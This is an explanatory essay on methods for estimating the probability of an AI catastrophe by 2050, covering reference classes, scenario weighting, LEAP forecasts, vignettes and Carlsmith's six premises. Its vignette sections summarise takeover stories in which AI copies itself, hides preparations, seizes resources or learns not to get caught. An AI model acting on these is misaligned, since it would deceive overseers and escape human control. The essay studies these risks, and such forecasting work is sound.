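Steinhardt selected his properties by studying disasters, which is evidence that P(property | catastrophe) is high. To get a rate, we also need P(property), which means counting the harmless things that had the property too. For example, most pathogens never cause a pandemic, and most organisations never start a war. In one study that Freitas-Groff uses, each predatory mammal introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

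Suppose one in 10,000 new things causes a catastrophe, one in fifty has a certain property, and every past catastrophe came from something with that property. Something with the property is then fifty times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the average new thing, but the chance is still only one in 200. A second property that was equally informative and independent of the first would raise it to one in four. AI may combine properties that almost nothing has combined before, and we can't tell from the historical record whether their effects multiply.

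### How far to move from the technology rate

The best reason to stay near the low rate for technologies is that people design AI and can test, repair and restrict it, whereas mammoths had no control over how humans developed. Novelty alone is a weak reason to reject the comparison with technologies, because every major technology was unprecedented in some way. The high rates for species come almost entirely from humans, who are a single case. If AI improves gradually, people may also have time to develop defences, as African mammals did against humans.

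On the other hand, past technologies had no goals of their own, and their safety record may depend on that. The record is also short, covering only nine categories of threatening invention. Freitas-Groff calculates that if each category had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine. That doesn't make 40% plausible, but it shows that nine successes can rule out very little.

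The right class therefore depends on what kind of AI people build. Technology is the better comparison as long as people direct AI systems and can switch them off, but the species comparison is better, despite its poor data, if AI pursues its own goals and outperforms people at nearly everything. The combined weight on the species classes should roughly equal the probability that such AI arrives early enough to cause a catastrophe by 2050.

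As an example, take threatening inventions at 0.6%, other human species at 5.6%, and large mammals at 34%. The 0.6% works for catastrophe as well as extinction, since none of the inventions caused either. Suppose a forecaster gives these classes weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. Her prior, the probability she starts from before considering more specific evidence, is

0.7 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 5.6% + 0.1 × 34% ≈ 4.9%.

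Other weights give quite different priors:

| Inventions | Other human species | Large mammals | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 12% |

In the middle row, large mammals have only 10% of the weight but account for more than two thirds of the 4.9% prior. The estimate therefore depends heavily on that weight and on the assumption that AI could do by 2050 what took humans thousands of years. If only half of the harm in the two species classes would come by 2050, the prior falls to 2.7%.

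## Scenario sets and the probabilities attached to them

A forecaster who gives large mammals 10% of the weight is guessing what kind of AI people will build, and how soon. She can make this guess explicit by describing a few possible futures, called a scenario set, and estimating the probability of each and the risk of catastrophe in it. Planners used scenario sets long before anyone applied them to AI, usually without probabilities.

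### Planning without probabilities

Classical scenario planning starts with two questions that the planner can't answer and whose answers would change her plans. If each has two possible answers, combining them gives four futures. She briefly describes each one and checks how her plans would fare in it. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, drew up four futures for 2030 with two areas of uncertainty in mind. One was how fast AI would take off and whether one actor or several would lead. The other was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete.

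The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has a similar design. It uses the pace of AI progress and the concentration of AI development to produce five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre chose these scenarios partly because they are varied and thought-provoking, so that policymakers can test their plans against them.

Some planners refuse on principle to attach probabilities to scenarios. URENIO's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) reports that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable. If they are right, any probabilities would be invented, and a plan based on them would look better founded than it is. Planners can instead look for actions that help in every scenario. For example, a government that trains people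 to evaluate AI systems will benefit whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

Probabilities can also draw attention away from unlikely disasters. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that governments plan for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they think one is unlikely. They want governments to treat AI scenarios the same way.

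These are good reasons when preparation requires few resources or is useful in every scenario. But planners cannot prepare for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of its probability. Anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe has to make that judgement more precise.

### From scenarios to a probability

To produce an estimate, the scenarios must exclude one another, or the forecaster will count some futures twice. They must also cover everything that could happen. Each then needs a weight, which is its probability, and a conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if that scenario happens. The law of total probability combines them:

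P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ),

where C is the catastrophe and S₁ to Sₙ are the scenarios, whose weights add up to 100%.

Scenarios written for planning often break these rules. The Centre's "Plateau" scenario has two endings. In one, AI progress levels off. In the other, a company's last big training run produces a breakthrough, and a research group then strips the safeguards from a rival's freely available model. A forecaster asked for the probability of "Plateau" wouldn't know whether to include the breakthrough. The Metaculus set combines the speed of progress with the number of leaders, so it may have no obvious place for fast progress by many competitors. Neither set had to meet the rules, because both were made for other purposes.

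The simplest way to close gaps in a set of scenarios is to add one called "anything else". Even a 5% weight on it would add one percentage point to the estimate if the risk of catastrophe in that scenario were 20%.

The Centre's two variables can illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance. She thinks one actor would dominate with probability 70% if progress is fast and 30% if it is gradual:

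| Future | Weight | Risk of catastrophe by 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one dominant actor | 21% | 6% | 1.26% |
| Fast, several competitors | 9% | 10% | 0.90% |
| Gradual, one dominant actor | 21% | 1% | 0.21% |
| Gradual, several competitors | 49% | 2% | 0.98% |
| Total | 100% | – | 3.35% |

The fast futures have less than a third of the weight but contribute almost two thirds of the risk. The weights also have to reflect how the two variables are connected. One actor dominates in 42% of her futures overall, so treating the variables as independent would give the first row a weight of 12.6% (42% × 30%) instead of 21%.

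When the scenarios are options a government can choose between, the government can compare the risk under each without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The Delphi study's policy scenarios allow this comparison because its experts judged the same AI risks with and without what the University of Queensland calls "pragmatic mitigations". Turning those results into a forecast would require a probability that people adopt the measures, and another scenario for half-measures.

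### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP's ninth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, provides conditional risks for catastrophe as defined here. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

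| By the end of | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without any condition on progress, the median expert gave 2% for 2050. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities and w were the weight on rapid progress, the law of total probability would give

2% = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1%, so w = 25%.

This is only a rough check, partly because LEAP also has a moderate scenario. If the risk in that scenario lies between the risks in the other two, the probability of rapid progress can be at most 25%. For example, if the moderate risk is 2%, the overall risk stays at 2% whenever slow progress is three times as likely as rapid progress, so rapid progress could have any probability from 0 to 25%.

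The other problem is that medians need not obey the law, even if every forecaster does. Suppose three forecasters all give rapid progress a 50% chance and slow progress the other 50%:

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 0.2% | 20% | 10.1% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 4% |

The medians imply a weight of 75% on rapid progress, although nobody in the group believes that. To avoid this, the organisers can do the calculation separately for each forecaster and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the share of catastrophic risk by 2100 that comes from AI. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

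These shares suggest that the experts expect about the same risk from other causes in both scenarios. With rapid progress, the medians for 2100 are 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the risk from AI is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. This calculation also mixes medians, so it is only a rough guide. The count of two plagues since the year 1 gives a similar figure, 7%, for the same period.

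The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050 and beyond. The 1% risk for slow progress therefore includes futures in which AI is still an assistant in 2030 but becomes far more capable in 2038. A forecaster could apply the law of total probability again within the slow scenario. For example, she might give a late surge a 40% chance and put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2.5% with a surge and almost zero without one, for a total of about 1%.

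The gap between 1% and 5% also doesn't measure how much risk slowing AI down would remove. Rapid progress would be evidence that governments hadn't restrained it and that companies were racing, and both could raise the risk in other ways. Slower progress would have drawbacks as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives median forecasts of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

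### The dispute over LEAP's weights

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Its first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. The 23% is close to the 25% calculated above, but the two measure different things, because LEAP's figure is a forecast of how panellists will judge AI progress.

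Critics objected that this is a forecast of a vote share. A candidate whom a forecaster expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning, and the forecast share alone doesn't reveal that chance. The same holds for LEAP. Let p be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it otherwise. The share she should expect is

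a × p + b × (1 − p).

LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so a forecaster's best answer is the average vote share she expects. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, she should answer 36%. If she answers 23% with the same expectations about the panel, she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Her answer equals her probability of rapid progress if she expects the whole panel to get it right.

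Few panellists are likely to have worked through this. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one later admitted misreading the question. So nobody can tell how much of the 23% reflects beliefs about AI rather than beliefs about the panel.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, while anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. It may be right about that, but the mistake matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the 23% as a weight for the "rapid" scenario.

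Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected less still had to choose among the three scenarios. The Institute replied that, under "best match", the slow scenario also covers anything slower. The three scenarios then cover every possibility, but a forecaster who pictures only the world described may give a conditional risk that doesn't fit the wider range.

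A simpler method would be to ask each forecaster when the rapid scenario will arrive, and use their probability that it arrives by the end of 2030 as the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that forecasters were asked for such dates in LEAP's eighth round.

### Linking scenarios to short-range questions

Forecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a year or two than on the shape of the world in 2050. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, proposed using the short-range questions to judge scenarios. Planners would write the scenarios first, then find clusters of questions whose answers would give early signs of which future was emerging.

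Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) illustrated this with COVID-19. In one scenario, people bring the virus under control quickly and life returns to normal. In another, it persists and globalisation unravels. Questions about vaccine trials, border closures and trade volumes could help tell these futures apart long before either was complete. A cluster of such questions is better than a single one because any one answer may be high or low for unrelated reasons.

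The 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute was an early attempt to do this for AI. Subject experts listed and ranked developments that could push the world towards each of the four futures for 2030. The organisers then wrote forecasting questions about the twenty or so most important developments, along with policies that might affect them. For example, the median probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on computer hardware policy.

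The workshop lasted two days and had about 20 participants, with five or six forecasting each question on average. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more thought or evidence could easily change them. With so few forecasters per question, one person's change of mind can noticeably shift the median. The workshop is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a source of scenario probabilities.

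*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) turned the approach into a repeatable procedure. A team breaks each scenario into the forces that would drive it and the visible signals those forces would produce, then writes precise questions about the signals for forecasters to answer. The team revises the scenarios as the forecasts change and re-examines its assumptions when an answer is surprising. This takes years of upkeep, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which carried out the work, has since closed.

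Sarma and colleagues give similar advice, in a review that language models mostly drafted and the authors checked. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising a plan around one number. They also want more conditional questions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help a government judge whether its own actions would change that chance. Their review concerns when human-level AI will arrive, so it helps more with assigning probabilities to scenarios than with estimating the risk of catastrophe within each one.

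### How early signs change the weights

Bayes' theorem shows how far an early sign should move the weights. With two scenarios, it is easiest to use odds:

new odds of rapid progress = old odds × P(sign | rapid) / P(sign | slow).

Cybercrime losses are one possible sign of how fast AI is progressing. The median LEAP expert expected Americans to report $31 billion in losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% weight on rapid progress, or odds of 1 to 3, and thinks losses have a 55% chance of passing $30 billion if progress is rapid and a 25% chance if it is slow. If losses pass $30 billion, her odds rise by a factor of 2.2, raising the weight to 42%. With LEAP's conditional risks, her probability of catastrophe by 2050 rises from 2% to 2.7%. If losses stay below $30 billion, the weight falls to 17% and the probability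 to 1.7%.

Stronger evidence would change her estimate more. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. They cite an example from December 2025, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take people nearly five hours. Later models have managed longer ones. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI has a 90% chance of completing weeks-long projects by a certain date if progress is rapid, and a 10% chance if it is slow. Her probability of catastrophe would rise to 4% if AI completed them by then and fall to 1.1% if it didn't.

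She can use this to choose which questions to follow. On average, the cybercrime figure would move her estimate by about 0.45 percentage points, and the software projects would move it by 1.2. This average change is a simple measure of the value of information, which is high when the answer is uncertain and would change the estimate a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used a fuller version when it tested ways of finding useful questions about AI risk.

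Several signs together can justify a large change in the weights, but only if they provide separate evidence. Two independent signs as strong as the cybercrime figure would raise the weight on rapid progress from 25% to 62%. But if the signs are programming tests that measure nearly the same skill, two should count as little more than one. The calculation assumes that a sign affects only the weights, and not the risk within each scenario. Heavy cybercrime losses might show that defences are poor, which could raise the risk in both scenarios.

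A precisely worded forecasting question can exclude the kind of event it was meant to cover. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because both models were already out, but forecasters should still take it into account when updating their scenarios.

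For similar reasons, Sarma and colleagues recommend in their review that thresholds be used as occasions to reassess, rather than to trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy, and people disputed what each one meant at the time.

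Early signs help much less to settle how dangerous rapid progress would be. If everyone correctly concluded in 2030 that progress had been rapid, a forecaster with LEAP's median risks would raise their estimate from 2% to 5%, while someone who thinks rapid progress brings a 60% risk would move to 60%.

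## Vignettes and what they can show

When two forecasters disagree about how dangerous rapid AI progress would be, each can try to write down how a catastrophe would come about. A vignette is one detailed story of this kind, with actors, dates and causes. It follows a single path within the broad range of futures that a scenario in a scenario set covers. The scenario "rapid progress by 2030" could easily have a 25% chance, but a vignette in which a particular company's AI escapes in a particular month has almost no chance of coming true as written.

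Vignettes can still inform an estimate, because the writer has to explain how each event leads to the next. If a forecaster believes AI could overpower humanity but can't write a believable story in which it does, she has some reason to lower her estimate, though a weak one, since she may not know enough about hacking or armies.

### Steinhardt's four vignettes

Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023) contains four vignettes. They all assume a successor to GPT-4 that programs, hacks and persuades better than people, thinks faster, and plans at least as well. Three involve what he calls unwanted drives, consistent patterns of behaviour that push the world towards an outcome nobody wanted.

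| Vignette | How it starts | Why it is hard to stop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive for information | A user keeps an AI collecting facts for weeks, and this drive overrides its safety training | The AI copies itself and reacts faster than people can plan | A conflict that humanity might lose |
| Economic competition | Companies train AI to make ruthless business decisions | One AI hides its preparations inside products that people want | The AI controls most of the world's resources |
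| Cyberattack | A government's hacking AI makes copies of itself, and some ignore the limits on their target | The copies adapt to every repair | People permanently lose the use of digital devices |
| Engineered pathogen | Terrorists steal an AI that is expert in biology | The disease would spread more easily than natural ones | The group threatens to release it |

Steinhardt considers each story too specific to be likely. For each one, he gives a 3–20% chance that "something like it" is *possible*, which is different from the chance that it happens. Adding the four ranges to get 12–80% does not produce a meaningful probability. To estimate the chance that a story happens, a forecaster also needs the probability that such a capable AI exists and the probability that events take this course if they can. If those are 80% and 10%, for example, a 10% chance that the story is possible becomes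 a 0.8% chance that it happens.

Steinhardt's "catastrophic" outcomes include permanent disempowerment and the permanent loss of key infrastructure, and he doesn't specify in any of his four stories that more than a tenth of humanity dies. Losing every computer might cause famine on that scale, but a forecaster would also have to estimate how likely such a famine is.

Steinhardt's probability of catastrophe fell moderately after he looked into the details, because hacking and bioweapons turned out to be harder than he expected. Two biology experts leaned towards thinking his exact pathogen story was infeasible. They thought other routes could more plausibly kill 1–10% of the world's population, which is below the threshold for a catastrophe as defined here. Steinhardt finally ranked economic competition and the cyberattack as most plausible, then the drive for information, then the pathogen.

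### Testing stories by criticising them

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set up a routine for this kind of checking. People wrote future histories of AI, asked others which parts were unrealistic, and revised them until the objections subsided. One aim was to check whether abstract claims about extinction or safety had any believable concrete version. In its workshop plan, AI Impacts gave "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as an example of a useful objection.

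Suppose the writer answers that objection by adding a war that distracts the government. The story now seems more realistic, but it is less likely than the version that left the government's inaction unexplained, because it also requires a war. The writer has learned that catastrophe requires the government to fail, which should usually lower her estimate. The project also had no systematic way of choosing which stories to write, so the share of its vignettes that end badly is not evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

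Some vignettes are mainly meant to explain a mechanism. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes companies that respond to each case of AI misbehaviour by training against it. Reported incidents become rare, but only because the AI has learned not to get caught. Karnofsky thinks the details are very unlikely to match the future. But in many other futures it would also matter whether anyone could tell a safe AI from one that hides its misbehaviour. A fall in reported incidents wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, because it could happen with either kind of AI.

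### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is probably the best-known AI vignette. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. A fictional company automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

Its writers included many checkable predictions, so that they could later compare the story's pace with reality. They graded the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

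| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It admits that some of the qualitative predictions were easy because they were already true when the story came out. The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead.

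Some of the grades are doubtful. The programming score rose by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, but Epoch AI now rates that test as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The story also scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mostly because its writers had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. The AI Futures Project later told a reader that this grade was arguably too harsh.

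One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue later moved further ahead of the scenario's prediction, while the valuation roughly caught up with its prediction. The predictions for 2026 are steeper. AI 2027 predicts that the leading company will reach $55 billion in annualised revenue, nearly three times OpenAI's figure for 2025, and a $2.5 trillion valuation.

The project's method is to stretch or compress the rest of the story to fit the measured pace:

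new date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace.

In the story, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or December 2027 to May 2029. The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress slower than predicted matters a lot for anyone planning for 2028, but very little for a forecast to 2050. At 65% of the predicted pace, the deadly ending moves from mid-2030 to about May 2033. The pace would have to fall to about 20% of the prediction to move the ending past 2050. None of the graded predictions tests whether superhuman AI would turn against people, or whether it would succeed if it did.

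Other vignettes have underestimated the pace of progress. *The next decades might be wild* places many developments in the 2030s that its author later expected before 2030. He also thought that most of its specific predictions were too precise, though he still found writing it a good way to clarify his views.

### Why detail is persuasive

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

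The combined event can't be more likely, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving the analysts a reason for it. In the paper's most famous problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. Of these, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

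Each cause added to a good vignette makes the ending easier to believe but lowers the probability of the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found the same effect when one group of forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations than another group gave to the suspension alone. If each of ten details in a vignette has an 80% chance given those before it, all ten will be right only 11% of the time.

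Counting cases can help. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second group got the higher figure from 65% of the students. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made it higher. A forecaster can similarly imagine 1,000 futures and estimate how many contain a catastrophe of any kind, then how many of those follow the story.

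### Routes people list and routes they forget

Having several stories can also distort a forecaster's estimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The students' average for "natural causes" was 58%, but their averages for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. Their average for unnatural causes was 32%, but their averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The averages for all six specific causes therefore added up to 126%.

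Support theory explains this by assuming that people judge how much support they can find for a description of an event, rather than for the event itself. If s is the support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting a hypothesis into parts reminds people of reasons they had overlooked, so the parts together usually get at least as much support as the whole. For example, suppose a forecaster assigns a support of 2 to "AI catastrophe" and 98 to "no AI catastrophe", which gives a probability of 2%. If she then considers four routes to catastrophe separately and assigns each a support of 1.5, the probability rises to 6 / (6 + 98), or 5.8%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

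The higher figure could be right, since the list may have reminded her of real dangers. But she has examined only one side in detail. She can correct this by also listing ways the world could avoid catastrophe, such as slower progress, successful safety research, or early accidents that lead to strict rules. Listing good outcomes can inflate their total probability too, so she should compare her estimates from before and after making each list.

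By contrast, people tend to underestimate routes that nobody lists. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw six kinds of fault gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of those kinds, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. The second group should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but gave only 14%.

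A forecaster with four vivid AI stories may give too much probability to those four and too little to everything else, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### From a story to an estimate

To use a vignette, a forecaster can keep only the steps that the catastrophe depends on, then widen each one to include anything that would have the same effect. In Steinhardt's story about economic competition, the important steps are that people give AI a lot of power, that an AI tries to take control, and that people can't stop it. The rest can change:

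| Detail in the story | Wider class |
|---|---|
| A private company uses the AI | Any company, government or army does |
| Competition makes the AI ruthless | Anything gives an AI goals that people don't share |
| The AI attacks through household robots | It has any means of killing people or cutting off essential supplies |

The date in a vignette usually needs widening to a range as well. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says not to take 2030 literally, because the year could also be 2035 or 2040. It groups bad outcomes into families of scenarios, which can overlap.

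Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that people hand AI enough power in time for a catastrophe by 2050. If they do, she gives a 10% chance that an AI tries to take control, and if one tries, a 10% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years and before the deadline. The class then has a probability of

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

For the original story, she must also multiply by the chances that a company's AI is responsible (say 50%), that competition made it ruthless (20%) and that it attacks through household robots (5%). That leaves 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The class is 200 times as likely as the story, so she can't reject the class just because the story is far-fetched.

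Widening a story can also show that it is incomplete. A reader of Steinhardt's post objected that if one user could give an AI a dangerous drive for information, ten thousand out of a hundred million users would be doing something similar. More attempts mean more chances of disaster, but people would probably see many of them fail and learn of the danger. The forecaster should consider both the number of attempts and how people would respond to the failures.

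Next she estimates the other two classes. She counts each catastrophe only under its initial cause, so the classes don't overlap. Suppose she gives 0.2% to AI attacks or failures that destroy infrastructure and 0.8% to people using AI to make biological weapons. With the 0.5% for AI taking control, her three classes add up to 1.5%.

She still has to allow for routes she hasn't imagined. If these make up a share u of the total risk, then

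total = listed risk / (1 − u).

She can estimate u by asking people who haven't seen her list to write vignettes of their own. If three out of ten fit none of her classes, u is roughly 30%, and the total becomes 1.5% / 0.7, or 2.1%. With only ten vignettes, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 7% to 65%, which gives totals from 1.6% to 4.3%. The writers may also overlook the same scenarios she did, or prefer unusual stories to likely ones. But a rough estimate is still better than leaving u at zero.

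### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write a detailed story of a catastrophe and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers would then update the overall risk estimate, publish it with the story, and start another round. The proposal builds on a United States terrorism insurance programme, which already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks.

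The model divides possible events into unimagined events, imagined events that haven't happened, and observed events. Writing stories moves events from unimagined to imagined, and history moves some of them to observed. For each kind of event, the expected yearly loss is

λ × ξ,

where λ is the number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each.

Suppose a familiar kind of AI accident happens once every five years and costs $10 billion, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An imagined catastrophe would happen once a century and cost $1 trillion, which adds $10 billion a year. The total is $12 billion, but an analyst who considers only observed events gets $2 billion. If she also picks up a fraction π of the imagined risk by thinking about it casually, her error is

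(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

With π at 20%, this is −0.8 × $10 billion, so her estimate is $8 billion too low.

But this formula compares her with the team that speculates, and that team may be wrong. If the imagined catastrophe would really happen only once in a thousand years, the true total is $3 billion. Using observed events alone would then give an error of $1 billion, while the speculating team's error would be $9 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but they assume these average to zero.

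The meaning of "biased" also matters here. Suppose someone watches for ten years for an event that happens once a century, and estimates its rate by dividing the number of events by the number of years. About 90% of the time she sees nothing and estimates zero. Otherwise she usually sees one event and estimates a rate ten times too high. Her estimates are right on average, so a statistician would normally call the method unbiased. But whenever the event hasn't happened yet, her estimate is too low. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are in that position now, so they can't rely on the method being right on average.

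Some of the model's other assumptions are doubtful for AI. It treats catastrophes as arriving at random at a steady rate, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one successful attack can lead to others and that a failure in one system can spread to the rest. They also suggest keeping some of the stories secret, because a misaligned AI might learn which dangers people had imagined and choose something else.

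Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the teams can also prevent exaggeration, because the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. In their model, this works if the underwriters correct their estimates more strongly as the imagined disaster gets worse. There is little reason to expect them to do so for disasters far larger than any they have priced. The detail in the story about Poland also misled the analysts in Istanbul, even though they hadn't written it.

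The proposal calls for stories rich in causal detail, which should help the underwriters estimate damage and find ways to prevent it. The same detail could mislead them when they estimate probability. Carpenter and colleagues think the best way to test whether their process is useful is to run it, and a trial could easily check for this problem. The organisers could give some underwriters the full story and others only a description of the wider class of events. If the first group gives the story a higher probability than the second gives the whole class, the detail has misled the first group.

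## Breaking the probability into steps

Widening a vignette leaves a forecaster with a few steps that must all happen, and she multiplies their probabilities to get a total. Some researchers have used this method, called decomposition, on the whole argument that AI could end in disaster. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The multiplication rule is exact, but the result can be wrong if the forecaster misjudges a step or if a disaster could happen without following these steps.

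### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

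Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith published their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| By 2070, given the rows above | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
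|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
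| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith thought alignment might be hard because developers select AI systems for good behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. He kept his probability below 50% because he expected testing to reveal many problems before release. He also weighed opposing considerations when he gave a 40% probability to permanent loss of power. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but people who had failed to stop AI from doing that much harm might also fail to stop it from doing more.

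He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. The 5% is still useful as a worked example, but it hasn't been his estimate since then.

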